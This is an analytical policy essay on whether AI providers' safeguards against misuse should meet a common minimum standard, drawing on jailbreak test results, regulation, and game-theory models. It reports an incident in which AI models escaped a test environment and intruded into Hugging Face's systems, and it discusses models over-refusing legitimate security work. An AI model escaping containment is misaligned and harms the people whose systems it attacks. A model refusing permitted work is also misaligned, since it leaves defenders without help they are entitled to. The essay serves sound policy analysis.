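They are much less useful against a determined attacker, because a model can refuse plain questions and still be easy to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of 360 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 95.8%. All four models would have met a 95% threshold on those requests, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every direct request but almost no jailbreaks. The Chinese requirements mention malware and chemical and biological weapons as longer-term concerns, but set no separate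 pass mark for them.

### Voluntary promises, shared warnings and government tests

Before most of these laws existed, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks below thresholds it set itself.

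The promise to publish led twelve developers to release frameworks, and lawmakers have since used such documents as a reference. But compliance was uneven. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared eight developers and listed a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, which included no penalty for breaking them. It later released GLM-5.3, in which Anthropic found no meaningful safeguards.

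Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member finds a jailbreak that works on several models, the others can fix it before an attacker tries it on theirs. The agreement doesn't oblige members to make their safeguards equally strong, and a company outside the Forum may not receive the warning.

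Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, have also tested models before release by agreement with developers. These tests can help companies improve, but a company can decline to take part, and neither institute was set up with the power to block a release. By contrast, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Agence Europe that the EU would require access to models where necessary from August 2026.

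### How authorities responded to sexualised images made with Grok

Authorities acted fastest against a safeguard failure that was public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Authorities in several countries acted within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
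|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened an investigation of X |
| 14–16 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then demanded that xAI stop |
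| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation of X |

On 9 January, X limited image generation on its network to paying users. About five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within a few weeks, after receiving assurances. But in early February, Reuters reported that Grok still often produced such images, even when reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

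The pressure changed X's policy in about two weeks but did not make Grok's refusals reliable. Competing models refused such requests, so it is technically possible to recognise them. These events don't show how many users moved to other image tools.

The authorities could act without a law on AI safeguards. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The images were public, the victims could complain, and much of the content was illegal however it was made. But when a model helps someone write malware in a private chat, there may be no visible evidence, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

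The EU then adopted a rule for all companies that, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, Help Net Security reports. This took about eleven months from the first complaints. The ban is much closer to a common minimum standard than the duty to publish a plan, because it specifies what no company's system may produce. Lawmakers could write it fairly simply because such images have no legitimate use. Hacking help is harder to ban this way, since defenders often need the same help as attackers.

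### The gap these rules left open

All four companies in FAR.AI's July 2026 test had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and published safety frameworks. California's law had been in force for half a year. Even so, outside biology, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cost at least 24 times as much to jailbreak as Google's or xAI's.

European enforcement began about two weeks after that result, so the result is not a fair test of it. The AI Office could now ask xAI to explain why Grok's safeguards were "sufficiently robust", citing the stronger models as evidence of what was possible. It could also evaluate Grok itself and request changes if it found a serious risk. xAI could reply that, under the tiers it had chosen, Grok was not capable enough to need stronger safeguards. xAI might also replace the model before the two sides settled the matter.

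The American state laws would have been less likely to close the gap. Under California's law, and under New York's once it takes effect, the state would need to show that a company had broken a specific duty, such as following its own framework, and having weaker safeguards than a competitor is not a violation. All four models would have passed China's test if it had used FAR.AI's plain requests.

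Most of the rules do not cover other gaps that have been measured. The cloud platforms that Unit 42 tested ran the same model behind filters of very different strength. The EU's safety chapter covers the model's developer, not each platform that sells access to it, and the state laws also focus on large developers. Neither the chapter nor these laws would usually require a small reseller, like the one that supplied the thief's password-stealing program, to make its service harder to misuse.

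## Should safeguards be the same across providers?

A provider that strengthens its safeguards pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other people, such as those a scammer would have robbed. The provider may also lose customers to a less strict competitor. These incentives help explain why safeguards remain uneven even among companies that have made similar promises, and the case for a common standard starts from them.

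### Why safeguards stay uneven

Strong safeguards take time to build and computing power to run. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested came from more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI seems to have designed that monitoring to watch its own agents, so filters against misuse may need more or less. Either way, a company that checks its models' work has to charge more, earn less or serve fewer people.

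Some customers also prefer permissive models. When David Slater of the security company Armadin told CyberScoop how GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had caught up with American models, he named "willingness" alongside intelligence and endurance. By this he meant a model's readiness to do offensive security work. Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that refusals will drive customers from American companies to Chinese ones. A provider can see lost customers in its sales figures, but it has no comparable figure for attacks prevented.

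Free riding, which means benefiting from a protection without contributing to it, weakens the incentive further. A provider that never investigates abuse still benefits when another company exposes a criminal network. If a poorly protected model contributes to an attack, the public may blame AI in general, so the careless company bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

### The weakest link

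In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer noted that free riding is less tempting here than with most shared benefits, because a higher wall elsewhere can't make up for a low one.

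Hal Varian applied this reasoning to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When a system is only as reliable as its weakest part, the person who gains least from effort, relative to its cost, determines how reliable it is for everyone. Adding more people makes such a system less reliable.

Suppose strong safeguards cost two AI providers, X and Y, 4 each. If both have strong safeguards, each gains 10 by avoiding lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. If either has weak safeguards, attackers go there and neither provider gets this benefit. The table shows the results, first when customers stay where they are, and then when customers worth 8 leave the stricter provider for the laxer one. The numbers are invented.

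| Safeguards | Customers stay (X, Y) | Customers worth 8 move (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| X strong, Y weak | −4, 0 | −12, 8 |
| X weak, Y strong | 0, −4 | 8, −12 |
| Both weak | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If customers stay, each provider does best by matching the other's safeguards. Two providers with strong safeguards have no reason to weaken them, since either one's payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if it did so alone. If both have weak safeguards, neither wants to strengthen them first, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −4. Each would invest if it trusted the other to do the same, so reliable information about competitors' safeguards might be enough to get both to invest.

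If customers move, a provider does better with weak safeguards whatever its competitor does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the competitor's safeguards are strong, and 0 instead of −12 if they are weak. Both providers therefore choose weak safeguards and get 0, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both chose strong ones. Information and good intentions no longer help, and only an outside penalty or reward changes the outcome. In this example, providers reach this point when the customers at stake are worth more than 6. The reports of security firms changing models suggest that some customers do leave over refusals, but do not show how much revenue is involved.

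A group of AI providers is only partly like a chain, which is as strong as its weakest link. The comparison holds for an attacker who can find the weakest provider, doesn't care how capable its model is and never gives up. The attackers in the choice model care about capability, and the casual one sometimes gives up. Many criminals still use commercial models even though some open-weight models have almost no safeguards, so one provider's safeguards have some effect without the others'. If the comparison held fully, those open-weight models would make every safeguard on a hosted model worthless.

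### Promises that depend on competitors

Two leading developers account for the weakest-link problem in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

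Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were once firm commitments. Other commitments remain firm, including one to have filters against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic introduced.

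Anthropic also promises to respond when competitors have stronger protections. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release. It will delay a release if all its competitors with "highly capable" models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic's own protection falls short of theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate AI research, so the promise to delay has little to do with scams or phishing.

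A favourable reading is that these clauses are realistic. If only one provider stays strict, it refuses its honest customers' requests while attackers get the same help elsewhere, so relaxing its safeguards does little extra harm. OpenAI's duty to announce the change would also alert governments to the careless competitor. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

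The critical reading of OpenAI's clause is that one careless company can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. If a competitor's safeguards rated 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rated 9, OpenAI could cut its own to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a deep cut, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The worse the competitor is, the easier it becomes to argue that relaxing safeguards adds little risk. If several companies had such clauses, each could justify its cut by pointing to the others. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the competitor improves.

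OpenAI's safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges, in an ordinary release decision, whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to announce how much this affected the decision.

On both readings, a company's safeguards may depend on the competitor with the weakest safeguards. An enforced minimum standard would limit how far that competitor could lower its safeguards, and therefore how far other companies could lower theirs to match.

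### What providers could have in common

A common standard could cover which uses are prohibited, how well models resist misuse in tests, how providers detect and report misuse, or how they share warnings. Governments could standardise any one of these without the others.

A common list of prohibited uses is easiest to write for acts that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis, with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners, published a list of AI risks that covers cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, how AI treats its users, and bias, but its first safety index scores only a few of them. A common list alone would change little, because the four models in FAR.AI's test already recognised almost every harmful request as harmful.

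A common minimum standard would make the most difference if it covered how well safeguards resist attacks in tests, which is where FAR.AI found the large differences between providers. Such a standard would require an agreed test and someone to run it.

Detection and reporting are harder to compare from outside. A rule could specify how quickly a provider reviews a flagged account and which cases it reports to the authorities. A regulator could check compliance by opening accounts, simulating misuse and timing the provider's response. The rule would need to cover hosts and resellers as well as developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to place security duties on services that host models and on companies that offer them to end users. Those duties mainly concern protecting systems from intruders, but a duty to detect misuse could apply to the same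 businesses.

Sharing warnings requires the least agreement about policy, because a provider that receives one can still apply its own rules. Providers would need a common format, a contact at each company, and a way for customers to challenge a mistaken warning. Small providers and resellers would have to take part too, since an attacker banned from the large services may well turn to them.

Providers may argue that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Under OpenAI's framework, robust refusals, monitoring and vetting of users are different grounds for claiming that a release is safe. A common minimum standard that tested only refusals would penalise a provider that catches abusers quickly, but one that allowed any combination of safeguards would be much harder to enforce.

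### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a floor

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its July 2026 test results, is the most concrete proposal for a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. It uses the same jailbreak building blocks as the test. To meet the standard, a developer needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that attackers cannot reliably get practical help from its model with any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks. Version 1.0 covers the same five domains as the test and sets no requirements for fraud, covert influence or account monitoring.

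Timm and colleagues explain that the right level of protection is hard to define, because it depends on who the attackers are, what they could do with a model's help and how else they might get it. A minimum is simpler because it requires only known defences that several competitors already run in products on sale. A developer can't plausibly object that these are impossible, and nobody has to agree first on how much risk society should accept.

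Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. A model that fails has a weakness that competitors have fixed, while one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the test doesn't cover. A government could use the standard to exclude models but not to certify them as safe.

Relying on existing defences also ties the standard to what the best companies choose to do. If they relax their safeguards, or nobody has a working defence against a new kind of attack, the standard stops getting stricter. FAR.AI plans regular revisions, which could also add a limit on over-refusal that version 1.0 lacks.

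FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI services they buy to meet the standard, use it to decide which models and domains most need limited testing time, and refer to it when coordinating with other countries. A purchasing rule could come first, because a government can choose its own suppliers without regulating anyone else.

The effect of a purchasing rule depends on whether providers' safeguards are already strong. In the earlier case where customers worth 8 move, a government contract worth 3 for any provider with strong safeguards would give two strong providers 9 each. Neither would gain by weakening its safeguards, because it would then get only 8. But if both start out weak, the first to strengthen its safeguards would still end up at −9. The contract would have to be worth more than 12 to persuade a provider to do so alone. Purchasing is therefore better at preserving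 a standard that most providers already meet than at establishing one. It also has little influence on a reseller that doesn't want government customers.

Governments could start coordinating without a treaty. Few would defend a model that helps people make nerve gas, so they might accept a common test for that danger while keeping different laws on speech. They could also accept one another's test results, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in every country.

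### Objections and replies

Rules for hosted services don't cover open-weight models. SANS, which trains security professionals, objected to American export controls on a single model, arguing that the capability "relocates to other frontier models, and to open-weight models". The move to other frontier models is a reason for a common standard, since a rule that covers all of them leaves attackers fewer alternatives. But attackers can also switch to open-weight models, so a minimum standard for closed models only delays them unless open-weight developers also have to meet it before they publish.

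Countries also disagree about what is harmful. China requires refusals on political subjects that other governments regard as protected speech, so no common list of prohibited uses could satisfy both sides. Anthropic proposes that countries harmonise their governance, "including standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom". Much of a common standard needs only agreement on evidence, because two governments can use the same test of how well safeguards resist attack even if they prohibit different uses. But a technique that makes refusals harder to defeat works for any subject, so it would also help a government that censors its citizens.

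A third concern is that identical defences may all fail together. Suppose there are four providers and a new jailbreak has a 5% chance of defeating each one's safeguards. If the defences are independent, the chance that it defeats at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If they are identical, the chance is only 5%, but a jailbreak that defeats one defeats all four. Variety therefore helps an attacker who needs only one provider, but with identical defences each failure is larger and more rewarding for attackers to find. A standard can avoid requiring identical methods by specifying the result instead, as FAR.AI's mostly does.

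Developers who know the exact jailbreaks in a fixed test could train their models to block those and little else. Timm and colleagues expected companies to patch widely circulated prompts, so they adapted the underlying methods instead of copying the wording. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks. A regulator could publish the types of attack that a model must resist but keep the test questions secret and change them regularly. It could also test through an ordinary customer account so that the developer can't treat the examiner differently. Developers would still train to the test to some extent, and they would have less reason to work on dangers that it leaves out.

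Compliance could favour large companies. A hypothetical annual cost of $5 million would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. But an exemption based on revenue would exempt a small company with a very capable model, so basing it on capability is safer. Governments could also pay for the tests, which are cheap compared with the defences. FAR.AI's jailbreak search cost a few thousand dollars for each weak model. Developers that already meet the standard would still gain an advantage over those that don't, which is a reason to treat the largest companies' support for regulation with some caution.

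Equal refusals also don't stop attackers from dividing a task among providers. An attacker can ask one provider for a program that searches files, another for one that sends data over the internet, and a third for help making a program start automatically. Each request has honest uses, so every provider may be right to answer, even under the strictest sensible policy. Although this objection holds for refusals, detection and shared warnings can help if one provider notices something else suspicious, such as a stolen payment card or a known address. They don't help if every part looks innocent, because no provider then has a warning to share.

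### Over-refusal and the researchers who left

A common standard could also make over-refusal worse. When one model refuses a researcher's legitimate request, the researcher can try another model. If every provider had to be equally strict, and each complied by refusing more, honest users would lose that option along with attackers.

The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours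 an analysis that would usually take days.

OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. They had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test and escaped the environment meant to contain them. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face did not affect the attack, because it did not come from any provider's customer.

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare a capable model of their own before an emergency, but stated that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further in an X post quoted by teiss, arguing that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions. According to teiss, AI companies hesitate to relax their safeguards because attackers have tricked models by presenting their work as defensive.

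Other security professionals described longer-running problems that month. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) and *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (Begeek, 2026) recount several complaints, some of which TechCrunch had reported on 23 July. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, complained that answers and limits changed almost daily, even for approved users. Thompson believes this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM.

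Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, said defenders need help that looks like attacking because trying to exploit a suspected flaw is often the only way to find out whether it is harmful in practice. The same test can later confirm that a repair works. An employee of a smartphone component maker said that, outside Anthropic's vetted programme, the model became almost useless as soon as it recognised a security task.

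Even an accurate filter will block many such people if most requests are honest. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them malicious, and its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones. It then stops 90 malicious requests and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of everything it blocks is legitimate work. (These figures are also invented.)

Vetted access is meant to stop filters from wrongly blocking honest requests. If approved users send 80% of the honest requests and the filter no longer applies to them, it wrongly blocks only 99 requests and still stops 90 malicious ones. OpenAI's programme offers approved users the kind of help Anley described. They can look for flaws, analyse malware and check repairs, but they need further approval for riskier work such as developing exploits.

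But vetting would not resolve every complaint. Thompson complained about inconsistency after approval, so providers would also have to make their models apply the approved permissions reliably. An organisation under attack on a Saturday can't wait for someone to review its application, though it could apply beforehand, just as Hugging Face recommends preparing a local model in advance. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, objected to large private companies deciding alone what security work is acceptable. A public standard for vetting might meet that objection.

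Confidentiality is a separate reason to leave hosted models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, uses leading hosted models mainly to understand how existing software works. His team prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, because an unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars and might leak from someone else's servers. Weaker refusals would not bring that work back to hosted models. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, uses AI only to understand code and build supporting tools, not to find flaws.

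These accounts come from a handful of people, several of whom sell security services, and don't show how many researchers have left. But there are signs of a wider movement. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are leading security companies to combine several models and run some themselves. Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls blocked legitimate work a "safety penalty" and advises organisations to track how often their models refuse. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, who argued in June that the American restrictions on Anthropic had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

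A floor could limit over-refusal as well as set a minimum for resistance. China's test already has both kinds of limit, and Artificial Analysis scores models on both. For cybersecurity, the harmless requests in the test should come from real defensive work, including incident logs full of attack commands, because an easy set of harmless questions would miss the problem Hugging Face had.

Shared vetting could also make a strict minimum standard easier for researchers to work under. Today a researcher applies separately to each company. If providers accepted approval from one trusted body, a researcher would apply once and could change models freely. But a thief who stole that credential could use it everywhere, so the body would need to be able to cancel it quickly at every provider. Thompson wants more open access combined with penalties for abuse, which also depends on providers being able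 to recognise people who have abused access before.

### Three designs and one attacker

We can compare three designs for a standard using the determined attacker from the choice model. Models A, B and C are worth 100, 80 and 50 to this attacker and cost 90, 30 and 5 to misuse. We add model D, which is downloadable, is worth 40 and costs 10 to run. A casual attacker gets half as much value from every model and faces the same costs.

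Under identical rules, every provider must make its model cost at least 60 to misuse. Suppose A's provider treats 60 as sufficient and lowers A's misuse cost from 90 to 60 to save money. Under a floor that rises with capability, each model must cost 5 more to misuse than it is worth, so the costs become 105 for A, 85 for B and 55 for C. Under disclosure alone, providers must publish their test results. Suppose bad publicity leads B's provider to raise B's misuse cost to 60, while C's provider ignores it. The table shows the determined attacker's net gain from each model and what each attacker chooses.

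| Design | A | B | C | D | Determined attacker | Casual attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 10 | 50 | 45 | 30 | B | C |
| Identical rules | 40 | 20 | −10 | 30 | A | D |
| Floor that rises with capability | −5 | −5 | −5 | 30 | D | D |
| Disclosure alone | 10 | 20 | 45 | 30 | C | C |

Identical rules give the worst result against the determined attacker, who now uses the most capable model. If A's provider had kept its safeguards at 90 instead of relaxing them, the attacker would have chosen D, as under the rising floor. A common minimum therefore needs protection against providers lowering their safeguards to meet it, which is more likely when clauses tie a company's safeguards to its competitors'.

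The rising floor leaves both attackers with only the downloadable model, D. For the determined attacker, the value of the help falls from 80 to 40. The casual attacker may not manage to run D at all, and would give up if doing so cost more than 20. But the rising floor works only if someone measures capability correctly before release. If a regulator judged B to be worth only 40, it would require safeguards that cost 45 to get past, and the determined attacker would go back to B for a gain of 35.

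Disclosure moves the determined attacker from B to C, whose help is less useful, but it doesn't stop the casual one. Publishing a ranking may also save attackers from having to search for weaker safeguards. But governments can introduce disclosure quickly and without committing to a particular level of protection. It also helps when each provider is willing to invest in safeguards if the others do, because it shows them whether the others have.

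Identical rules suit content that has no legitimate use and that even a weak model can produce, such as sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Tying these bans to a model's capability would only create exceptions. Every provider's models also need the same tests of how well they resist misuse, because otherwise a provider could adopt the bans while its models' refusals stayed weak.

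A minimum standard that rises with capability suits biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks, where a better model helps an attacker much more. OpenAI has called for mandatory, capability-based national regulation with common testing, and Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. In cybersecurity, the standard should come with access for vetted users and a limit on how often models refuse legitimate requests, and regulators should reconsider each restriction once a downloadable model has the same ability. There is less reason to relax restrictions on that schedule in biology, since defenders can't remove most biological dangers with a software update.

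No refusal test can reliably catch covert influence or most fraud, because the same political comment or polite business email could be honest or part of a dishonest campaign. OpenAI's framework leaves persuasion out of its capability thresholds and relies on usage rules and investigations instead. Requiring all providers to look for networks of abusive accounts, publish what they find and warn each other would do more against these abuses than requiring them all to refuse the same requests. Providers would also need to publish how long each operation ran before they noticed it, because the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success.
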